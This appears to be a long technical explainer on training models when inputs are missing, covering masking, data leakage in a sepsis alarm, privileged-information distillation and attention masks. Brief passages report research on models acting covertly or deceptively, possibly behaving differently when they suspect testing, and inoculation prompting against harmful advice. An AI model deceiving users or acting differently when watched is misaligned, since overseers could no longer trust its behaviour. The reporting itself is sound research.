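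The best weights are found by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can handle. With *n* examples and *d* inputs, the program has roughly n·d unknowns, compared with n + d for an ordinary support vector machine. A thousand examples with a thousand inputs therefore give about a million unknowns instead of two thousand, and the researchers considered a million close to the practical limit.

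They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, with 50 training images per digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random, the method's error rate rose more slowly than an ordinary support vector machine's. On a public set of emails, it detected spam better than the ordinary classifier even when no words were missing, probably because the ordinary classifier had overfitted to its 50 training emails. On one researcher's own mail, it did better until about 20 words were missing, after which both classifiers did no better than guessing the more common class.

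Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious if failures are random. When the researchers deleted 50 random pixels from images of the digits 4 and 7, the best value of *K* was only 25. They chose *K* using validation images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images, so a user who does not know how many inputs will fail should expect somewhat worse results. The method better suits an opponent who deliberately removes inputs, such as a spammer who avoids telltale words.

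| Option | What the developer must know in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Which combinations will occur | One training run per combination |
| Imputation | How the hidden values depend on the visible ones | A second model, and often several runs per prediction |
| Worst-case training | How many inputs may be missing | A much larger optimisation problem |
| Knockout | Roughly which inputs go missing together | Model capacity and training time shared between masks |
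| Masked copies in each batch | Roughly how much will be missing | Twice as many examples per training step |

### Hiding whole channels

When a sensor fails, it usually loses all its readings at once, so training should often hide whole channels instead of scattered readings. The robots described earlier failed almost every time when a single camera stopped showing the objects.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of masking on a task that identifies trees from a street photograph and an aerial one. An image network converts each photograph into a list of features, and during training they hid either random features or one photograph's whole list. With only the street photograph, hiding whole lists gave an F1 score of 0.417, hiding random features gave 0.381, and no masking gave 0.357. With only the aerial photograph, the scores were 0.309, 0.284 and 0.313. Hiding whole lists, which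 matches the effect of a missing photograph, scored higher than hiding random features in both tests, but with only the aerial photograph it did not improve on training without masking.

Sleep recordings also vary in which inputs they include. A full hospital study records brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity, heartbeat and breathing, while a home device may record only one or two of these. In *Hypnos*, Carter and Tarassenko (2026) trained a model on more than 20,000 overnight recordings with up to eight channels. Their default method divides the channels into random groups and prevents the model from combining information across groups. This uses all the recorded data and trains the model on many subsets of the channels.

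The table shows how well different versions identified sleep stages, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human experts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column averages the results for one brain-wave channel, two eye-movement channels, and three channels of heartbeat and breathing.

| Training | All eight channels | Reduced sets |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.792 | 0.659 |
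| Each channel hidden half the time | 0.795 | 0.672 |
| Channels divided into random groups | 0.797 | 0.676 |
| No exchange between channels at all | 0.773 | 0.656 |

Random groups and ordinary masking performed nearly equally, although the researchers had expected random groups to do better. Both improved the scores on reduced sets by less than 0.02, whereas removing channels from the unmasked model had lowered scores by 0.133. Most of that drop is probably due to lost information, since three breathing and heartbeat channels cannot replace a recording of brain waves. Confirming this would require models trained separately on each reduced set. Learning from each channel in isolation (last row) gave the lowest scores in both columns, so it is no substitute for random masks.

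### How many inputs to hide, and how to mark them

*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) uses random masks to reduce a model's dependence on single inputs. ACE is a family of neural networks that predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeat the step to simulate decades. Earlier versions that received the level of carbon dioxide appeared to use its steady rise to track the passage of time. When researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the atmosphere simulated by one version did not warm at the expected rate, even though sea temperatures also indicate warming.

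The new version receives no carbon dioxide data and has 43 other input variables. At each training step, the developers hide from 0 to 20 variables, with each number equally likely. They replace a hidden variable with its average, which is also an ordinary real value, so the network needs a mask indicator for each variable to show whether it is hidden. Supplying the indicators as extra input channels led to better long simulations of air temperature than feeding them into the network's normalisation layers, or doing both. Each version was trained only once, on a coarse grid. Every version received the indicators in some form, so the test does not measure how much worse the network would be without them.

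The researchers also tried hiding each variable independently with a probability of 23%, which hides as many variables on average as the original method. This worked about as well in one of two set-ups, but in the other it was hardly better than no masking.

One possible reason is that the independent method almost never leaves the input complete. With 43 variables, the chance of hiding none is 0.767⁴³, or about one in 90,000, compared with one in 21 under the original method. Users always run this model with complete inputs, so the independent method barely trains it for the task it will perform. This cannot be the full explanation, since the two methods did equally well in the other set-up. But two masking schemes that hide the same number of variables on average can still train a model very differently, so developers should check how often each scheme produces the cases they care about.

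### Training on the masks that occur in use

Masked diffusion language models generate text by starting with a row of mask tokens and filling them in over several steps, in any order. Standard training hides random words, but in use the model usually fills in the words it is most confident about first, so only a tiny fraction of the possible masks ever occur. According to the theory, training on random masks still leads to the right predictions eventually, but much of the training goes into masks that never occur in use.

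Kim and colleagues' method, PUMA, masks words in training the same way the model does in use. It starts with a fully masked text and finds the positions where the current model is most confident. It then reveals the correct words at those positions, regardless of what the model predicted, and trains on each partly masked text along the way. The choice of positions depends only on words already visible, so the best possible predictions stay the same, by the cancellation described above.

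On mathematics problems, a model with 125 million weights needed up to 2.3 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy as with random masks. Each step took slightly longer, so the speedup in actual time was about 2.1 times. When both models started from a conventional language model, the advantage grew to about four times fewer steps. It also held when the researchers changed the rule for choosing which words to fill in, so the model had not simply adapted to one rule.

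PUMA also improved a model with seven billion weights during later training on programming tasks. The model's score on one benchmark rose by about 10 points, compared with at most 3 with random masks. These results are consistent with the theory, which describes the end result of training with unlimited capacity and data. When training is limited, the choice of masks determines how quickly the model learns the predictions its users need.

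### Performance when nothing is missing

Training with random masks sometimes harms a model's performance on complete inputs and sometimes improves it. Masks may harm performance by using up capacity and training time, or improve it by preventing overfitting or making the model learn from weaker inputs.

| Task and measure | Trained on full inputs | Random-mask training |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, six datasets (accuracy) | – | 0.7 points lower on average |
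| Prostate cancer (F1) | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Tree identification (F1) | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Sleep stages (kappa) | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| Air temperature, with global mean removal (error in °C, lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Air temperature, without global mean removal (error in °C, lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Most of the differences are small. The tree scores, for instance, differ by less than the usual variation between training runs. Knockout and the full-input model also outlined brain tumours equally well when all four scans were available.

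In climate models, masking helped more when combined with global mean removal, which subtracts the Earth's average surface temperature from every temperature field and gives it to the network as a separate input. With global mean removal, masking reduced the temperature error for 2015–2024, a period outside the training data, and lowered the long-term error for 47 of 51 output variables. Without it, masking raised the temperature error and helped only 18 of the 51. Yermakov and colleagues trained each of these models only once. In five runs on a coarser grid, masking reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.17 with global mean removal, but only from 0.51 to 0.48 without it, so the benefit with global mean removal looks real, while the harm without it may partly be chance. In every version, masking worsened predictions of total atmospheric water for 2015–2024.

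#### Inputs that were always hidden in training

Random-mask training includes some examples in which each input is visible. The strict hidden/shown condition has no such examples, so the theory gives no guarantee.

In the two-input example, if X1 is always zero in training, its weight has no effect on the loss and stays at its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The weight on X2 becomes 0.9, and the error with X1 hidden is 0.29. When X1 appears in testing, its leftover weight determines whether the error rises or falls. The error falls to 0.26 if that weight is 0.1, but rises to 0.35 if it is 0.5 and to 0.73 if it is −0.5.

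Yet in *The Confounder Trap*, a text model trained on masked documents generally did better on complete documents than on masked ones. The researchers wanted to estimate how the wording of a product review affects its readers, by comparing positive and negative reviews that are otherwise alike. A model that recognises the positive and negative words can separate the two groups almost perfectly, which leaves no similar reviews to compare. They therefore masked those words in training and restored them for testing.

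Masking words can be worse than leaving them in. If every positive review contains one of the listed words and no negative review does, the mask token itself identifies the positive reviews. A model that sees the complete text can rely on the rest of the review if it never learned to connect those words with positive or negative reviews.

This method estimated the effect with less error than any competing method in three of four simulated settings. To check that the two groups stayed comparable, the researchers also measured the share of test reviews that the model gave a 10% to 90% chance of being positive. The share was 87% to 98% for the method with masked training and 2% to 6% for an earlier method trained on complete text. Masking does not explain the whole difference, because the new method also penalises extreme probabilities directly.

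The text model had an advantage over the two-input example because it was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that had already learned from ordinary text. Its weights for the masked words were therefore not random when those words reappeared. A network trained from random weights lacks this preparation, so its developers should make each input that may be available in use visible in at least some training examples.

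## Training with information that will be absent in use

Random masks suit inputs that are sometimes missing, but some information in the training records is always missing when the model makes its predictions, perhaps because it costs too much or does not exist yet. Training on this information by accident is a mistake called data leakage, but researchers call the information privileged when developers use it on purpose to help the model learn.

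### Leakage in a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model's first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a warning is most useful before that order, when this input is still empty.

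The training labels had a related flaw. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health research institute IHPI, the developers dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They took each patient's highest score, first over the whole stay and then over shorter periods.

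| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that counts every score until the criteria were met credits the model with many warnings that came after clinicians had begun to act.

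Earlier predictions also use less data, so leaked orders explain only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier timing lowered both models' AUROC by the same 0.09, the other 0.06 of the Epic model's fall probably reflects its reliance on what clinicians had done.

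Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. This is a large improvement, but their definition of sepsis included only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. The test therefore can't show whether the model finds cases that clinicians miss altogether.

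Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently, so its scores could not influence anyone's orders. Under the same definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. But another measure, which rises when sepsis is more common among the patients tested, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The lactate comparison may therefore have involved a sicker group of patients, so leakage may not be the only explanation for the fall.

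An ordinary test on held-out records cannot expose leakage, because those records contain the same leak. Developers need to find out when each value entered the record and delete every value that arrived after the time when the prediction would have been useful. They should then retrain the model to avoid a mismatch loss.

### Why an ordinary input creates dependence

Training data can include useful information, called privileged information, that a model will not have in use. An online shop's records show which items customers clicked on, and a click is strong evidence of a purchase, but nobody has clicked yet when the shop decides which items to display. A hospital may have a specialist's written report on every old biopsy image, but a model that reads new images will not have these reports.

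If the developers simply add this information as another input, the model may not learn to use the other inputs well. In the earlier two-input example, the model trained with X1 made no use of X2, so its error without X1 was 1.10, compared with 0.29 for a model trained without X1.

### Predicting the information instead

An old remedy is to train the network to predict the privileged information. Caruana and de Sa (1996) showed in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* that this can help even with information that would be available in use.

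Their network had to calculate a smooth function of A + B, where A and B are numbers between −5 and 5. It received each number as a ten-digit binary code, so it first had to learn to decode the numbers. The extra information was the same function of A − B. Knowing A − B gives almost no information about A + B, but calculating either one requires the same decoding. The researchers trained networks with 16 hidden units on only 50 examples and repeated the experiment 50 times.

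| Use of the extra information | Average error on A + B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0648 |
| As an extra input | 0.0647 |
| As an extra output | 0.0631 |

The improvement is only about 2.5%, but it is statistically significant, whereas the extra input made no real difference. With two outputs, corrections from both tasks push the hidden units towards decoding A and B. The network would gain nothing if the two outputs shared no hidden units. After training, users can ignore the second output.

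In another experiment, the extra information was A and B, uncoded but with random noise. When the noise was low, they worked better as inputs, since the network could skip the decoding. As the noise grew, they became more useful as outputs, and using them as inputs eventually made the network worse than leaving them out. Caruana and de Sa explain that the noisy inputs account for part of the training signal, leaving less to teach the network the binary codes.

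Caruana's team wanted a neural network to predict patients' risk from pneumonia. They had laboratory results for past patients but would not have them for new ones. Training the network to predict these results as extra outputs worked better than estimating the results first and using the estimates as inputs.

### Learning from a better-informed teacher

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced the term "learning using privileged information" in 2009. They compared it to lessons from a teacher, who can explain each training example but will not be there for the exam. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, turned the idea into a procedure that works with any kind of model:

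1. Train a teacher model to predict the answer *y* from the privileged information.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities *s* for every training example. A setting called the temperature can make them less extreme.
3. Train a student model on the ordinary inputs, with the loss (1 − λ)·ℓ(y, q) + λ·ℓ(s, q).

Here *q* is the student's prediction, ℓ measures the error, and λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher instead of learning from the real answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The student never receives the privileged information as an input, so it cannot learn to rely on having it.

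The teacher's probabilities can be more informative than the answers alone. For example, a "yes" with a probability of 55% shows the student that the case was close. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that this may let the student learn faster. In the most favourable case, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of examples, so a thousand examples could reduce the error as much as a million would at the slower rate.

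Four simulations tested when this happens. Each gave the student 50 inputs and 200 training examples.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far each case is from the boundary between the classes | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The inputs without their random noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three inputs that determine the answer | 98% | 89% | 97% |
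| Three relevant inputs, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first and third simulations, the teacher knew about the rule linking the student's inputs to the answer, and the student could learn that rule. In the second, the teacher knew the noise-free values, but the student could not work them out because the noise was random. In the fourth, the rule was too complicated for the student's linear model.

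### Does the teacher add anything?

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues repeated the first simulation with more training data in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024). The student with a teacher scored 95% at every training set size, while the student without one scored 87% with 200 examples, 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. The teacher had made up for a shortage of data, and it no longer helped when there were 2,000 examples.

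They also repeated an experiment in which the teacher received full-size images of handwritten digits and the student received tiny versions. The original training had stopped after 50 passes through the data, and the advantage of having a teacher disappeared with longer training. The original comparison was also uneven, because the teacher had been trained for another 50 passes.

The results on four real datasets were no better. The table gives a rescaled AUROC for the first two, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking, and accuracy for the last two.

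| Task | Student alone | Student with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy? | 63.13 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The teachers did better on every task, so the privileged information was useful, but the students gained almost nothing from it. A teacher's high score is therefore no evidence that a student will benefit.

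For least squares there is a simple reason. Suppose the teacher receives both the ordinary and the privileged inputs, and the student imitates it on the same examples. The teacher's predictions differ from the real answers only by leftover errors, and least squares makes these errors uncorrelated with every input the teacher used, including all of the student's. The student therefore ends up with exactly the weights it would have learned from the real answers. (Provodin and colleagues calculate that the teacher makes the student's estimates slightly less reliable, but their calculation is approximate.)

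A teacher can help a student more if it labels additional examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a teacher on 300 clear photographs, then had it label all 50,000 in the training set for a student that received noisy versions. The student improved significantly, but not when the teacher labelled only the original 300.

*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, 2022) studies models that rank items, such as products in a shop. It reports that distillation did better than several alternatives on every dataset tested. But as the privileged information became more predictive, the student first improved and then got worse. The paper attributes the decline to the teacher, which gives highly variable labels when its information is very predictive.

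Suppose 5% of shoppers buy an item. If 10% click on it and half of those buy it, an accurate teacher that sees the clicks labels the clickers 0.5 and everyone else 0. These labels have a variance of 0.0225, compared with 0.0475 for the purchases themselves, so a student can learn from fewer of them. If only buyers click, the teacher's labels are identical to the purchases, so they are just as noisy.

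The disagreement is partly about when a teacher helps. Three of Provodin and colleagues' real datasets had between 90,000 and 900,000 records, and a teacher should help least when there is that much data. Their results do not rule out gains for a hospital with 200 labelled scans, but they do mean that anyone claiming such a gain should compare the student with an ordinary model that had the same data and at least as much training.

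### Withdrawing the information before training ends

Developers can also provide the information as an ordinary input at first, then remove it and continue training. The final stage matches the conditions of use, which gives the model time to adapt to the missing input.

In the two-input example, the weight on X2 would start at 0 when X1 was removed and rise towards 0.9. If each training step closed 1% of the remaining gap, the weight would be halfway there after 69 steps and 99% of the way after 459. Stopping early would leave some of the mismatch loss, but training for long enough would produce the same model as training without X1 from the start. Any lasting benefit has to come from internal features that a deeper network formed in the first stage and kept in the second.

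A method called TRAM trains a network with privileged information, which is available only in training, entering near the output. It then keeps the earlier layers and trains a new output stage without that information. In a simulation with many random labels, Provodin and colleagues found that TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network but reached the same final accuracy. TRAM did just as well when they replaced the privileged information with zeros, so its advantage came from the design of the network. The same control would be useful in tests of similar methods.

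### When the student cannot imitate the teacher

Imitation can fail badly when a model has to choose actions. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent facing four doors. The first opens with a fixed code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the other three, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the remaining two give −2 each.

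Suppose one of three unlocked doors gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2. A teacher that is given the location of the good door opens it immediately. A student without that information sees the teacher open each door equally often, so it learns to pick one at random, for an average return of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. The student could have got a return of 1 every time by learning the code, but the teacher never demonstrated that.

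Weihs and colleagues prove that perfect imitation always leads to this kind of averaging. With *o* for what the student observes and *s* for the full situation,

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o],

where π gives the probability of each action. This is the same weighted average that gives the best prediction when an input is hidden. It is also the best prediction of what the teacher will do, but the best prediction of a well-informed person's action can be a terrible action for someone who knows less.

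The student may also need to look for information that the teacher already has. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, describe a maze in which the teacher sees every neighbouring square and the student sees only the three in front. The student has to turn to look around, but it can't learn this by imitating the teacher, which never needs to do so.

A student can imitate its teacher exactly if, once the student's observation is known, the rest of the teacher's observation makes no difference to the teacher's action. If it does make a difference, small errors can accumulate over a long task. One upper bound on the resulting loss of reward is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound a hundred times larger.

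One solution is to imitate the teacher selectively. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's actions from the student's observations. The student imitates the teacher where this model succeeds and learns from rewards by trial and error where it fails. Over 13 tasks, this method did better than imitation alone, rewards alone, or one followed by the other.

The alternative is to restrict the teacher. Mammadov and colleagues train two encoders, one for each set of observations, to give matching outputs for the same moment and different outputs for different moments. The teacher acts only on these outputs, which keep mainly what both sets of observations have in common. Rewards do not update the encoders, because such updates would reintroduce the teacher's private information. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) applies a milder restriction to agents built on language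 models. Its teacher chooses actions as close as possible to those of a fully informed expert, while staying within a fixed distance of what an uninformed expert would do.

### Source labels, policies and better-informed copies

Developers can put almost any information in front of the text that a language model is trained on. Once that information is gone, the model still benefits only if it can work the information out or has stored it in its weights.

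**Source labels.** In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues placed each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would get used to documents without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion weights performed as well as one trained normally on 50% more text. The method also worked when meaningless codes replaced the addresses, so much of the benefit probably comes from indicating which documents share a source. A model can often infer a document's source from its style, so some of this information is still available in use.

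OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 to teach models its safety rules. A model first receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, selects the best responses. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to produce the selected reasoning and answers without them. Finally, they train the model further with reinforcement learning.

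This avoids the problem of the doors because the rules stay the same from one request to the next, so the model can memorise them. Memorising would not help it identify a door chosen at random each time. However, changing the rules later requires more training, since the old ones are now in the weights.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI used the method to train models not to deceive their users or act covertly. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. After training, the models' outputs also referred more often to the possibility of being tested, which may account for part of the fall.

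**Self-distillation.** A language model can teach itself if one copy has more information in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same question, but showed only one of them a worked example of the task. The copy without the example wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities for each word towards those of the copy with the example. The model learned new tasks better than with ordinary training on the worked examples, and forgot less of what it already knew.

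The method works best when the question contains everything needed to find the answer, as in mathematics. It is riskier when the informed copy has facts that the student cannot obtain. Suppose the right answer is A in half of all cases and B in the other half, and nothing in the question distinguishes them. The informed copy gives the right answer 98% of the time, gives the wrong one 1% of the time, and says "I don't know" the remaining 1%. A student that matches its average behaviour will answer A or B 99% of the time, although it is always guessing. It does not learn to admit ignorance because the informed copy rarely needs to.

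### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately creates a dependence on the missing information, which has so far been something to avoid. Developers can use it when training data teach something useful together with something harmful, such as good programming mixed with insecure code. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the harmful behaviour. They leave the instruction out in use, and the harmful behaviour should then largely disappear.

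The mechanism is probably the same as in undertraining. If the instruction raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 90%, the remaining error falls from 99% to 10%, so training puts much less pressure on the model to become harmful in general. This requires an instruction that means something to the model, because a meaningless tag would not make the harmful answer more likely.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether a model can learn the meaning of a prompt before being trained with it. They invented a token for a special "quarantine" setting and trained a model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of documents about it. In these documents, AI systems behave badly inside the setting and normally outside it. They then trained the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial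 or sporting advice, with a prompt that placed it in quarantine. In some versions, the replies were also in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English, and these styles stood for harmless things worth learning.

Without the token in the prompt, the model gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a matching model that had not been trained on the documents. Across six broader tests of harmful behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The unwanted behaviour fell by a little under 60%, but the styles still partly carried over to ordinary use. Using the same prompts without the earlier documents brought no reduction, which confirms that the token needed a meaning to work.

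Ordinary inoculation prompting, which used 64 wordings of a plain instruction to give harmful advice, worked better. It reduced bad advice more, preserved the styles better, and did about as well on the broader tests. It also required no special documents.

Prompts that resembled the training prompts also brought back some of the harmful behaviour, even when the token was absent. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model with prompts similar to the instruction, as well as with the instruction removed, because users will sometimes write such prompts by chance and an attacker may do so on purpose. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights.

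### Keep it, withdraw it or never show it

The choice depends on whether the information will be there at the moment of use and, if not, whether the model can recover it.

| The information in use | What to do in training |
|---|---|
| Always available in time | Keep it as an ordinary input |
| Sometimes available | Keep it, with random masks |
| Absent, but the model can infer it from other inputs or memorise it | Predict it as an extra output, give it to a teacher, or withdraw it before training ends |
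| Absent, and the model cannot recover it | Never show it to the model; if a teacher has it, restrict the teacher or let the student learn from results |
| Absent on purpose, because it marks unwanted behaviour | Show it with every example of that behaviour, then test prompts that resemble it |

When developers train a model with information that will be absent in use, they should also train one without any help from that information, with as much computation as the teacher and student used together. If the information does not improve results by more than the variation between runs, the simpler model is the better choice because it cannot have learned to depend on something it will not get.

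## Hiding earlier text, reasoning and internal features in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Developers can therefore hide from the model its own earlier steps and written reasoning, as well as the user's text. They can also switch off parts of its internal calculations.

### How a mask blocks earlier tokens

Most language models are transformers, in which tokens exchange information through attention. At every layer, each token has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token *i* reads from token *j*, the model multiplies *i*'s query by *j*'s key, which gives a score sᵢⱼ. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

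wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + mᵢₖ).

Token *i* receives the average of all tokens' values, including its own, weighted by these weights. The mask *m* is 0 where reading is allowed and −∞ where it is not. Since exp(−∞) is zero, a blocked token gets no weight.

Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a mask blocks the first token, the other two weights rise to 73% and 27%. Blocking a token this way needs no replacement value, but it increases the contribution of the remaining tokens, and the result may be a combination that did not occur in training.

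A mask also has to block indirect routes. If the last token cannot attend to the first but can attend to the second, and the second has attended to the first, the hidden information can still reach the last token one layer later.

Ordinary language models use a causal mask, which lets each token read only itself and earlier tokens. In *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024) let prompt tokens read later parts of the prompt too, since the whole prompt is available before the model starts its reply. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models on 170,000 reasoning questions with one mask or the other, then swapped the masks. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

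| Later words of the prompt | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| shown/shown | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| hidden/hidden | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| shown/hidden | 35.1% | 64.4% |
| hidden/shown | 0.0% | 5.5% |

For the smaller model, the information loss is 5.3 points and the mismatch loss is 28.2. Its shown/hidden score is about what guessing would give. Showing the later words to a model trained without them lowered the score further, to 0.0%. This is far below guessing, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The two crossed conditions may differ because the models' earlier training used the causal mask, so returning to that mask was a smaller change than leaving it for the first time.

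### Crossed masks in backtracking search

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests every combination of two masks in small transformers that solve puzzles by trial and error. In the logic problems, each variable must be made true or false so that every condition holds, such as "A or B or not C". The transformer picks a variable and a value, a conventional program works out the consequences, and the transformer decides whether to continue or go back. In the graph-colouring problems, the transformer colours connected points so that no two neighbours match.

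Both masks hide the model's earlier steps. The selective mask leaves the original problem visible. The blanket mask hides the problem too, so the model can read only a description of the current state.

| Text of the problem | Logic problems solved | Graph colouring solved |
|---|---|---|
| shown/shown | 59.0% | 47.5% |
| hidden/hidden | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| shown/hidden | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| hidden/shown | 27.0% | 4.5% |

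Models trained without the problem text did as well as models trained with it, so they lost no information they needed. The description of the current state was probably enough, because it lists the values still open to each variable. When the researchers removed those lists from the logic problems, models with either mask solved only 13% to 14% of them.

The mismatch loss on the logic problems was 51 points. Phua and colleagues conclude that the two masks lead to different internal representations. The scores show that two sets of weights can solve a task equally well and still not work with each other's masks, but they don't measure the representations directly. The researchers also reject the idea that extra text merely draws attention away from the current state. Their argument is convincing for the shown/hidden model, which had less to read than in training, but less so for the hidden/shown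 model, which had never learned to ignore the problem text.

The crossed test used a single random seed. In a related comparison with five seeds, matched scores varied by roughly 1 to 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of more than 30 points. The gap between 27.0% and 10.5% is less certain.

#### Earlier steps that do not matter

In these puzzles, whether the solver should continue or go back depends only on the current state. Phua and colleagues tested whether models learn this in their main experiment, which used different settings from the crossed test. An ordinary transformer, trained with all its earlier steps visible, solved 16.5% of logic problems when it could see those steps in testing and 4.8% when it could not. A transformer trained with a mask hiding the steps solved 93.4% without them. The extra input made training worse here, so the information loss is negative.

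To see how the ordinary model used its history, the researchers gave it the same state after two different sequences of steps. It chose the same action both times in only 71% of cases, while the model trained with the mask always did.

Random masking, the remedy from an earlier section, failed here. A model trained with each earlier step dropped half the time solved only 3.8% of problems when all the steps were removed. With 20 earlier steps, this training hides the whole history in about one in a million examples, so the model almost never trains on the case it is tested on. That rarity cannot be the full explanation, because a model trained on a "null history" version of the data solved only 4.2%.

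Even the masked model solved only 28.9% when the earlier steps stayed in the sequence, although it could not read them. Phua and colleagues attribute this to position numbers, which still included the hidden steps and so rose beyond the range used in training.

#### When crossing the masks is harmless

Some language models save computation with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only selected parts of the earlier text. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a model trained this way on three trillion tokens had almost the same loss throughout training as one with full attention, which covers all the earlier text. *SSA* (2025) argues that a model trained with full attention can do worse when tested with sparse attention than a model trained with sparse attention, because its training and testing conditions differ. It also predicts that a model trained with sparse attention may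 fail to benefit from full attention.

*DashAttention* (2026) found no such penalty. Its sparse-trained models, run with full attention, averaged 33.8, 37.0 and 48.7 on a benchmark of long texts at three sizes, compared with 32.5, 37.4 and 47.7 for models trained with full attention. This is probably because sparse attention hides the parts that matter least. In the MiniMax experiments, the selected parts accounted for most of the attention weight, so restoring the rest should change little. The masks in the puzzle experiment, by contrast, hid text regardless of how much the model would have attended to it.

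### Teacher forcing

When a language model learns to write an answer, developers normally show it the correct earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. For a question *p* and a correct answer r₁, r₂, …, training maximises

Σᵢ log q(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability the model gives to the next correct token. In use, the model has only its own earlier tokens.

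In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that seeing the correct earlier tokens during training can prevent a model from learning the task. This problem is separate from the familiar objection that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error.

Their example is finding a path through a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead out from a central point, and the model receives the starting point, a goal at the end of one arm, and all the connections in random order. Suppose the arms are 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→4, and the goal is 4. The answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. The only real decision is whether to go first to 8 or to 3. It is easiest to decide by working backwards from the goal, since 7 leads to 4, 3 leads to 7, and 5 leads to 3.

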